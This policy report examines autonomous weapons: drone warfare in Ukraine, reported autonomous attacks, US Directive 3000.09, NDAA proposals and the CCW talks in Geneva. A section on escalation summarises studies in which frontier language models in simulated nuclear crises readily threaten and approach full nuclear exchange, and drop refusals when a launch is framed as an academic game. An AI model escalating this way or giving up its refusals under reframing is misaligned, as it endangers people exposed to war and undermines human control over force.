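One way to avoid jamming is to replace the radio with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre as it flies, and jammers cannot interrupt the video and commands the fibre carries. Both armies now use these drones, commonly at ranges of 10 to 20 kilometres. The reel takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, and the fibre can snag or break. But the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment, so fibre is better than terminal guidance at protecting a civilian who appears late.

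Better radios also help operators stay connected to their drones. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine drones that used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming defeated them. Skydio then developed a model that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS. A second drone can also relay the signal over a hill, though one is not always available.

When a target cannot move, people can choose it before launch, so the drone does not have to. Ukrainian drones that attack Russian oil refineries cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Their flight plans usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, and an onboard computer works out the drone's position by comparing the view below with stored satellite and terrain data. One operator told CSIS that he receives a 15- to 20-page description of the target and the mission before each flight. Choosing targets in advance depends on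 the quality of the information about them, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

Approving a category of targets in advance, such as any tank in a certain area, is different because the weapon still chooses which one to attack.

A weapon that searches by itself could be the only way to destroy in time a mobile target deep behind heavy jamming, such as a missile launcher that has moved since the last satellite picture. Nobody can give the weapon the target's location in advance, a drone's fibre-optic cable will not reach that far, and the launcher may fire before a crewed aircraft arrives.

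### Attacks too fast for people

Speed is a strong reason for automatic defence against missiles, and it is why ships' defensive guns have an automatic mode. Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 700 metres a second, it arrives 40 seconds later. A trained crew could perhaps judge one missile in that time, but if eight arrive together, the crew has five seconds for each, including the time needed to shoot.

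The slow attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities leave much more time for a human decision. A propeller-driven one flies at about 180 kilometres an hour, so if a radar detects it 50 kilometres away, the defenders have almost 17 minutes. Ukraine increasingly destroys these drones with interceptor drones. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the interceptors succeed up to 95% of the time with AI assistance and account for nearly 30% of aerial kills. The defence ministry's rules require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, so if crews follow them, one of the most successful uses of AI in the war includes a human check.

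A small drone diving at a trench is a harder case. If it flies at 100 kilometres an hour and soldiers first notice it 300 metres away, they have 11 seconds before it reaches them. The Fourth Law has proposed sentry drones that would watch the sky and take off by themselves to ram attacking drones. These would need little human judgment, because they would target only other drones, and few civilian objects fly low over a trench at that speed.

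Attacking armies want speed more often than they need it. Marina Miron of King's College London explained how the battlefield systems Delta (Ukraine) and Svod (Russia) combine reports from drones and other sensors on a shared map (*‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). When a drone spots something, she said, the software can pass its position to the nearest artillery unit, and the process from detection to strike may take only minutes. If it takes five minutes, including 30 seconds for an officer's decision, removing the officer saves only a tenth of the time.

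Both sides claim that a commander still chooses among the options the software presents. Miron thinks it is impossible to find out how true that is, and says that commanders under pressure often do what the AI suggests. This is automation bias again, and faster software makes it worse because the officer's decision becomes the slowest step.

### More drones than operators

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 but has far fewer soldiers than Russia. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian military's central aim is to replace its soldiers in direct combat with uncrewed systems.

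Terminal guidance already does much to relieve the shortage of pilots. A pilot who flew eight missions a day would average 1.2 hits at a hit rate of 15% and six at 75%, five times as many, while still choosing every target. Guidance also makes it easier to find pilots, because soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

An army can send fewer soldiers to the front and still have humans make as many of the decisions. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People operated the machines remotely.

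Drones could also fly themselves to an area and alert an operator to make a choice only when they find a possible target. If a flight takes 20 minutes and a choice takes one, one operator could in principle serve 20 drones. But the drones would have to arrive one at a time, and each would need a working link when the operator was needed. If all 20 arrived together, the last would circle for 19 minutes while its battery ran down. A shortage of operators is therefore not a serious argument for machine selection unless many drones attack at once or jamming also cuts their links.

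### What drones in Ukraine choose for themselves

In early 2025, Bondar found that people still decided what to attack and that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, but this has since started to change.

Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that it was using Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, the company of former Google head Eric Schmidt. The AI can pick out a target, lock on and guide the drone to it, and the drone can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). It is unclear from that description whether soldiers normally let the AI choose the target. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is also testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. These tests appear to conflict with the ministry's rules, which UNITED24 Media describes as prohibiting fully autonomous operation.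 According to the same article, Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons.

Ukrainian officials say Russia has tested autonomous versions of its cheap Molniya attack drone around the city of Zaporizhzhia since May (Meduza, *NYT*, 2026, summarizing a New York Times investigation). By 3 July, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash was calling their use there massive (Kostenko, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, 2026).

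Fully autonomous drones are still a small part of the war in Ukraine. Until this summer, both armies' only large-scale use of machine vision was to lock on to targets that operators had chosen. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. She worries that the incentives to use them will lead armies to sideline human decisions about proportionality and civilians.

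### Three reported attacks without a human decision

The Libyan case rests on a few sentences in the UN report that accompanied the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). In March 2020, forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar were retreating from Tripoli. The panel wrote that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted them down. It said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.

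The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do but did not establish that it chose a target in any particular attack. Because the panel used the word "or", its report does not identify which weapon hit which convoy. The panel wrote that Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties but did not attribute any death to the Kargu-2. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the report did not specify whether anyone had been killed. The manufacturer denies that the drone can strike autonomously. The case therefore shows only that such an attack may have happened.

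A more explicit claim comes from a single source, the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He told New Scientist in June 2026 that about two years earlier Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator mode", with no link to an operator, and that they would attack everything they saw. Piloted drones then flew over the area and found that "a couple of soldiers" and a truck had been hit. Nobody watched the attack, so another weapon could have killed the soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed.

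Even if the account of the test is true, it is weak evidence that the attack required autonomy. Piloted drones reached the same place soon afterwards and sent back pictures, so pilots might have been able to carry out the attack too.

The best-documented case is the attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. It flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Investigators who examined the wreckage of several such drones found cameras and small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck was not encrypted, and that its code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

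A missing antenna proves that nobody controlled the drone by radio after launch, but that would also be true of a missile flying to fixed coordinates. The main evidence that the drone selected a target is the code, which comes from one side in the war. The New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but as Meduza points out, the article does not show the one that killed the three people. The evidence is still much better than for Libya or Bakhmut. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

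The operators made the most important choice in this attack when they directed the drone to a particular petrol station. The software apparently chose a propane tank there, but the drone failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded without reaching the tank, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Requiring a human to approve the tank would probably have changed nothing, because people willing to attack a city petrol station would have approved it. Propane tanks don't move, so the operators could have chosen one from a picture before launch and hardly needed the software to do it.

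### What rivals are building

Governments also fear that they will lose to an enemy that does not require human decisions if they insist on them. In LB.ua, Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law said that the development of this technology can no longer be stopped. His company sells guidance modules, but evidence from Russia partly supports him. Ukrainian intelligence found the same type of Nvidia computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Markings showed that the computer was made in March 2025, long after Western countries had restricted exports. Nvidia says it does not sell these computers in Russia and cannot track resales.

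Russian developers also seem to be getting help from general-purpose AI. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) describes an Anthropic report that Russian operators have handed whole espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents. Even if an American developer refuses to let the US government use its model in autonomous weapons, an enemy can still use AI to build them.

Much less is known about China. Its military writers have predicted "intelligentised" warfare for years, and the army showed several types of uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Outsiders can learn from parades and doctrine what China wants others to believe about its forces, but not whether its drones choose targets or how well they do it. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have no combat wreckage to examine either. The United States cited China's advantage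 in numbers as the main reason for its Replicator programme, which it announced in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems.

The competition argument is a good reason to study these weapons and develop defences against them, but a weaker reason to copy them. The best defence against a drone that hunts for propane tanks is an interceptor, which can operate under a rule that a person verifies its target. An army that could not destroy mobile launchers protected by jamming would be at a real disadvantage against rivals that could, but this is a much narrower need for autonomous weapons than the argument usually implies.

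### Whether machines could start or widen a war

The opposing argument is that autonomous weapons on both sides could turn a small incident into a war. Suppose one navy sets its patrol drones to point a targeting radar at anything within ten kilometres, and another sets its drones to fire at anything that points a targeting radar at them. Each rule seems defensive by itself, but together they start a battle whenever the drones meet, before either admiral knows about it.

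Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9% in a few minutes before they mostly recovered. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast. No outside authority can do that in a battle, but people can pause before deciding to fire. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

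RAND, an American research institute, explored the risk in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Human players managed a future confrontation in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines to signal resolve, which an opponent could easily misread. A single game about imagined technology can show that this kind of escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is.

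More recent studies put frontier models in the role of national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models including GPT-5.2 managed simulated nuclear crises by choosing moves from a numbered scale, on which the use of tactical nuclear weapons began at 450 and a full nuclear exchange was 1,000. All the models readily made nuclear threats, but they used tactical weapons less often and rarely reached a full exchange. When they were losing, they never made even a symbolic concession, and they de-escalated only by choosing less aggressive moves.

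GPT-5.2 twice reached 1,000, the level for full nuclear war, without choosing it. It picked 950 in one case and 725 in the other, and a random element in the simulation raised both to 1,000. Counting these cases as decisions to start a full nuclear war would be misleading, but they are a fair warning about models that escalate close to that level, since real crises include accidents too.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models read the same account of nine rounds of escalation between two invented countries, then choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10 for the final round. Only the language varies. Level 10 is a launch, which destroys the other country and wins the game with no possibility of retaliation. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same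 decision as a move in an academic game. Refusals that depend on how the question is worded would be a poor safeguard in a command centre.

The design also removes fear of retaliation, the main reason real leaders have for not launching, so the models' choices are weak evidence of how they would behave against a nuclear-armed enemy. In both studies of frontier models, the model advises or replaces a president. Neither study tests what happens when two fleets of drones meet, and a drone's recognition chip does not choose a strategy in a crisis.

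People escalate too, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Uncrewed weapons can sometimes make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

The evidence for accidental escalation is limited, but an army could guard against it without giving up much that it would need in a war. It could require a human decision for every attack in peacetime and in a crisis, except to stop incoming missiles. The danger is greatest before a war, when patrols from rival countries watch each other and one shot could start the fighting. At that stage radios usually work, and there are few enough drones for people to supervise. The need for autonomy is greatest once a large war is under way, when a single unintended shot matters less.

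### Where the need is real

| Mission | What makes a human decision difficult | Whether the machine has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping several fast missiles at once | Only seconds to react | Yes, among incoming missiles |
| Stopping slow attack drones | Large numbers | Usually not, because there are minutes to decide |
| Hitting a vehicle near the front | Jamming around the target | No, because a pilot can lock on first or use a fibre |
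| Hitting a refinery or other fixed site | No link for much of the flight | No, because people can choose it before launch |
| Finding a mobile launcher behind heavy jamming | No link when the target comes into view | Probably, if the attack cannot wait |
| Hunting individual soldiers | Jamming and too few pilots | Nobody has shown that it does |

Missile defence and attacks on mobile launchers both involve military targets with a fairly distinctive shape or behaviour, and in both a delay could lead to many deaths. The ICRC's proposal would allow autonomous weapons for both, but only in places without civilians, so it would rule out using them against a launcher parked in a village. Military need and the protection of civilians conflict most directly in cases like this.

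The case for letting drones hunt soldiers is much weaker. Pilots already kill soldiers in large numbers with drones controlled by radio or optical fibre, and terminal guidance makes each pilot several times more effective. Autonomous drones might kill more soldiers or require fewer pilots, which gives an army that is short of people a strong motive to try them. But autonomy here would be useful rather than necessary, and attacks on soldiers are where software is least able to tell who may lawfully be killed.

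## What United States rules require

No American rule specifically forbids a drone that hunts individual soldiers, though the military need for one is doubtful. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which binds only the Department of Defense. The department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026, the president ordered a rewrite, and House and Senate committees proposed adding their own rules to the annual defence bill.

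### The human-judgment standard

The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it does not define, but some of its other requirements are more specific. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 text, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the weapon's status, and switch its functions on and off by a clear procedure.

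These rules do not require a person to decide on each attack. The six loitering munitions hunting tanks in a desert valley could meet the standard if they stayed inside the area, stopped on time and behaved as the officers who launched them expected. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a similar reading by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. In Sayler's view, the standard requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually.

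A Pentagon official described the policy differently in June 2026, telling NOTUS that the department ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive. If the phrase means, as it usually does, that a person approves each target, the official's account of the directive is wrong. The account is accurate only if a person who decides to deploy a weapon counts as being in the loop. The official also did not explain which decisions are "critical". A member of Congress who took the statement at face value might conclude that the Pentagon requires a person to approve each target, a rule it has never adopted.

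### What the Pentagon must test

The directive's testing duties apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. The armed services must check hardware and software rigorously and run realistic trials against an adversary who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. If engineers change a weapon after its first operational tests, testers must confirm that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing.

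These are sensible responses to enemies who invent new camouflage and to retrained models that make new mistakes. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but doesn't specify any thresholds. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

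Officials have to accept some risk, because only a weapon that never fires carries none. The directive lets them set the limit low enough to require tens of thousands of trials or high enough to require only a few hundred.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, which begins after the early design work: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before fielding (being made available for operational use), with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

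In the first review, the officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps attacks within the intended time and area. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they examine the test results, training and instructions for use, and need a completed legal review.

An approved weapon may have to go through both reviews again if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. For example, a drone approved to attack tanks in a desert would probably need new approval to attack trucks in a city.

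The table applies the rules to six weapons. The entries follow from the wording of the directive and are not official rulings.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that locks on to a vehicle its pilot has chosen, and has no mode for choosing its own target | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Automatic gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles while a sailor can stop it | No | It defends people against objects under supervision |
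| Automatic gun that defends an uncrewed boat against drones while an operator can stop it | No | It defends a deployed uncrewed vessel against objects under supervision |
| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against objects |
| Munition that searches for radars and destroys them | Yes | No exemption covers it |
| Drone that searches for soldiers and kills them | Yes | No exemption covers it |

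The directive requires the same kind of review for the last two weapons, and American officials could approve both or reject both. The ICRC, by contrast, would permit the weapon that hunts radars, within strict limits, and ban the one that hunts soldiers. When the Pentagon issued the current version of the directive, Horowitz called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported.

Outsiders know very little about how strict the reviews are. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had been reviewed, and Kahn found no evidence by March 2023 that this had changed. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. The Pentagon may have had no weapon that needed a review, or it may have kept its reviews secret. Kahn also wrote that some defence leaders had believed the review was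 a bureaucratic barrier to building any autonomous system, which could have discouraged them from proposing one.

### Waivers and reports to Congress

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", and any of the four officials who conduct them may ask for a waiver. The directive does not define an urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last. A waiver covers only the senior reviews. The human-judgment standard, the testing duties and the legal review by the service buying the weapon are in other parts of the directive and still apply.

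The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. It must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last.

Two earlier acts also require the Pentagon to brief the committees within 30 days of changing the directive and to report each year, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver.

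The committees should therefore know much more than the public does. But 30 days is long enough to use a weapon many times before they hear about it. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the law requires no update if a waiver lasts longer than the Pentagon estimated. They suggest requiring one, along with regular updates on waivers that have no end date.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

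On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The memorandum also requires an annual review to keep up with AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities" and to ensure that the Pentagon adopts systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the only public guide to the policy, and no public evidence shows what the rewrite would change. The Pentagon could have finished a new version and kept it internal, but it would still have to brief Congress.

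The memorandum's wording allows for either stricter or looser rules. Respecting the chain of command means that a machine may do only what its commanders have authorised, but they need not approve each target. Liang (2026) wrote in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" of AI had already implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints.

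Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. He told NOTUS that taking humans out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried, because he trusts the military to put reliability first when it chooses weapons. Commanders have a strong reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops, but less reason to worry about a weapon that is safe for its users and sometimes mistakes a farmer for a fighter. Just Security argued in July for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them.

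### The Senate committee's framework

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The rules on autonomous weapons in that version largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Liang notes that the committee also endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

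The bill would ban the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This would make the directive's standard law without defining "appropriate". But the committee added more specific requirements.

Human operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons. The effect depends on how long the supervision must last. If an operator had to be able to watch until impact, the rule would prohibit using a munition to search for mobile launchers beyond radio range, which is one of the few missions where a machine probably has to choose the target. If supervising the launch were enough, the rule would change little.

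Operators would also need a way to intervene in an attack or end it, and a fail-safe mechanism for taking manual control. Jamming could block both. A timer that destroys a drone after an hour would end the attack but would not give anyone manual control.

The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic a weapon used to select its targets. Investigators could use these records to tell whether the software misread a scene or correctly followed a bad instruction. The records would be harder to keep for a drone that explodes on impact, because it would have to transmit its data first.

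The committee also proposed an incident repository covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it as one of several important steps (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*). Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters. If a drone locks on to an ambulance and its operator stops it in time, engineers can correct the software before anyone dies. The benefit depends on units reporting such cases honestly, including ones that embarrass their commanders.

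The bill would write the directive's senior reviews into law and set criteria for operational testing. The Pentagon's testing office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, would have to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt. The bill does not directly address the existing waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

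The strictest rule is about nuclear weapons. The bill would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", with no exception for appropriate human judgment. It would not stop AI from proposing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill to ban that, but the committee did not adopt her proposal. A president could therefore still decide to launch on a model's recommendation, even if automation bias led the president to trust it too much.

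### The House version and the negotiated text

The House version left most of the details to the Pentagon, which would have had a year after enactment to update its policies, including the directive, whereas Trump's memorandum allowed 90 days. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility, with procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. These procedures would help investigators find the responsible officer after a bad strike, but that officer might only have ordered the launch.

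The House version is more explicit than the directive about decision-support systems. The directive does not apply to software such as Maven, which reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the updated policies would cover AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The Pentagon would need rules on testing, human involvement and auditing for such software. The committee also proposed its own programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

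The Senate never debated its committee's bill on the floor. A vote to begin debate on 14 July fell short of the 60 votes normally needed to end a filibuster. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records 50 senators in favour and 46 against. The House passed its bill on 22 July. Negotiators then worked from the two bills, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the resulting text on 8 December, which both chambers still had to pass.

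The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) keeps some proposals on testing, including a Senate provision on an alternative way of testing certain weapons programmes and a House plan for regional test hubs. It also has sections on the testing office's deputy directors and on access to the office's annual reports.

The procurement and research parts of the negotiated text have no section devoted to the Senate's framework or the House's update of the directive. The House had put its update in a later part, on cyberspace, so those two parts are not enough to tell whether either proposal survived. The committee versions are evidence of what lawmakers wanted, but they may differ from the final law.

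### A new command and a smaller testing office

While Congress was considering these rules, the Pentagon was reorganising itself to buy and use drones faster. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the creation of a manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems in July. On 30 September, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in today's armed forces. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) says the aim is to address a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology.

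The team setting up the command issued a memo on 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

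The Senate committee had proposed a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems, so support for one extends beyond Hegseth's office. The command would cover drones and robots in general, including those that people steer, so it is less alarming than its name suggests. Its commander would have to follow the directive like any other commander, and could not change a weapon to choose its own targets without the required approval. Officials outside the command would still conduct the senior reviews. But a command set up to speed up drone purchases will have good reason to see a slow review as an obstacle and to support a waiver.

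The testing office may be less able to resist that pressure. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reported, while the Senate committee wanted to give it more work. The office sets standards for realistic operational tests and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met them. With a third of the money and more weapons to examine, it would have to run fewer trials, rely more on simulation or leave more of the work to the services that want the weapons.

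The budget request is only a proposal, and Congress could restore the money. But the request is better evidence of the administration's priorities than its assurances about humans in the loop, because a testing standard protects people only if someone funds the tests.

### Flexible rules or an open question

Horowitz told NOTUS that he and his colleagues drafted the 2023 directive to be adaptable to new technology. There is a good case for this. A gun that shoots at missiles over open sea needs far less human judgment than a drone searching a town, so a rule written for one would be reckless or unworkable for the other. Congress would also have trouble keeping a detailed list of rules up to date. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that new technology could make a policy outdated within six months.

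Critics reply that a standard this flexible can permit almost anything. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, warned that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them. Tsotniashvili argued in Small Wars Journal (2026) that putting the directive into law is necessary but insufficient, because human oversight could still be "ceremonial". Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, added that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine what it does. Much of the relevant judgment would then happen before any officer uses the weapon.

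A vague standard can still be strong if public decisions clarify it. Negligence law requires "reasonable care", which is no more precise than "appropriate", but courts have decided thousands of negligence cases in public, so a driver or a surgeon can find out what the phrase means. The Pentagon decides in private what "appropriate" means for each weapon, and the officials who decide work for the department that wants the weapon. If it published short summaries of its reviews, omitting anything that would help an enemy, outsiders could learn whether it had ever rejected a weapon for allowing too little human judgment.

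## The negotiations on an international instrument

Congress can make rules only for American forces, so rules for other countries' forces would need an agreement between governments. The main talks take place in Geneva among the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). These states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 had joined the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the latest talks.

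### How one state can stop a decision

CCW meetings decide by consensus, without a vote. They adopt a text if no state objects, and a single objection blocks it even if the other 127 states agree. A state may let through a text it dislikes, as Turkey did in September 2026 after stating for the record that the experts' report created no new legal duties and should not become the basis of a binding treaty.

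Governments that favour the consensus rule argue that standards for weapons achieve little unless the countries that have the weapons accept them. But the rule also forces drafters to remove anything that any government refuses. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language in a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing, while "should" might have made existing legal duties look optional. On 3 September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, therefore deleted the whole paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

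### What the experts agreed in September

On the last day of the experts' session, Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that opposition from the United States and Russia had put agreement in doubt. The group adopted its report that evening, but Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

The report covers systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening, and whose use may cause death. It excludes weapons for which the people planning or carrying out the attack decide both the specific target and the moment to strike.

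States should use lethal autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command. According to 日本時事新聞, they should suitably limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should guard against biased data and automation bias, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. These measures resemble the ICRC's proposed restrictions, but "suitably" and "where feasible" let each army decide how strict to be.

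The wording on human control is just as flexible. Under the report, complying with the law of war requires "control and human judgment", but Italy pointed out that people may exercise these directly or indirectly. Turkey understands the phrase as not requiring constant direct control at every stage, and Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control. An officer who sets the area and hours for a loitering munition could claim to have exercised judgment indirectly, so the report does not require a human to decide to fire.

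### What they could not agree

France told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report confirms the two-tier approach. The ICRC thinks the experts failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and only confirmed general principles of the law of war. The ICRC is closer to the truth, because the report repeats that weapons and attacks that are already illegal remain illegal. It does not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and a ban on unpredictable ones was dropped despite broad support.

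Several other questions remain open, according to the transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France and the United States both want more work on when a state must repeat its legal review after modifying a weapon, a question that matters for software that changes every few weeks. France also wants to discuss limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. Panama regretted that practical guidance on applying human judgment and any mention of ethics had been dropped. Armenia had wanted language on transfers and the risk of weapons ending up in the wrong hands.

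States also disagree about how binding the remaining text is. Turkey, which has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, said that "must" in the report refers only to duties a state already has. On that reading, the same sentence could require France, but not Turkey, to conduct a legal review.

### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. It endorsed the report of the group of experts and told the group to write an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. It must then recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The table compares the decision with the proposals before the conference, as 日本時事新聞 summarised them.

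| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

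The decision is a small advance. The group's previous task was only to list elements of an instrument, preferably by the end of 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. That work took 30 days of formal meetings and lasted until September 2026. The group now has 20 days to turn those elements into an instrument and settle the harder questions it had put aside. The decision does not use the word "negotiate", so a government that wants only to discuss the law can do so without violating it.

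States at the conference also could not agree on much simpler matters: an agenda, rules of procedure and the opening part of a final declaration. The final document does not name the governments that objected.

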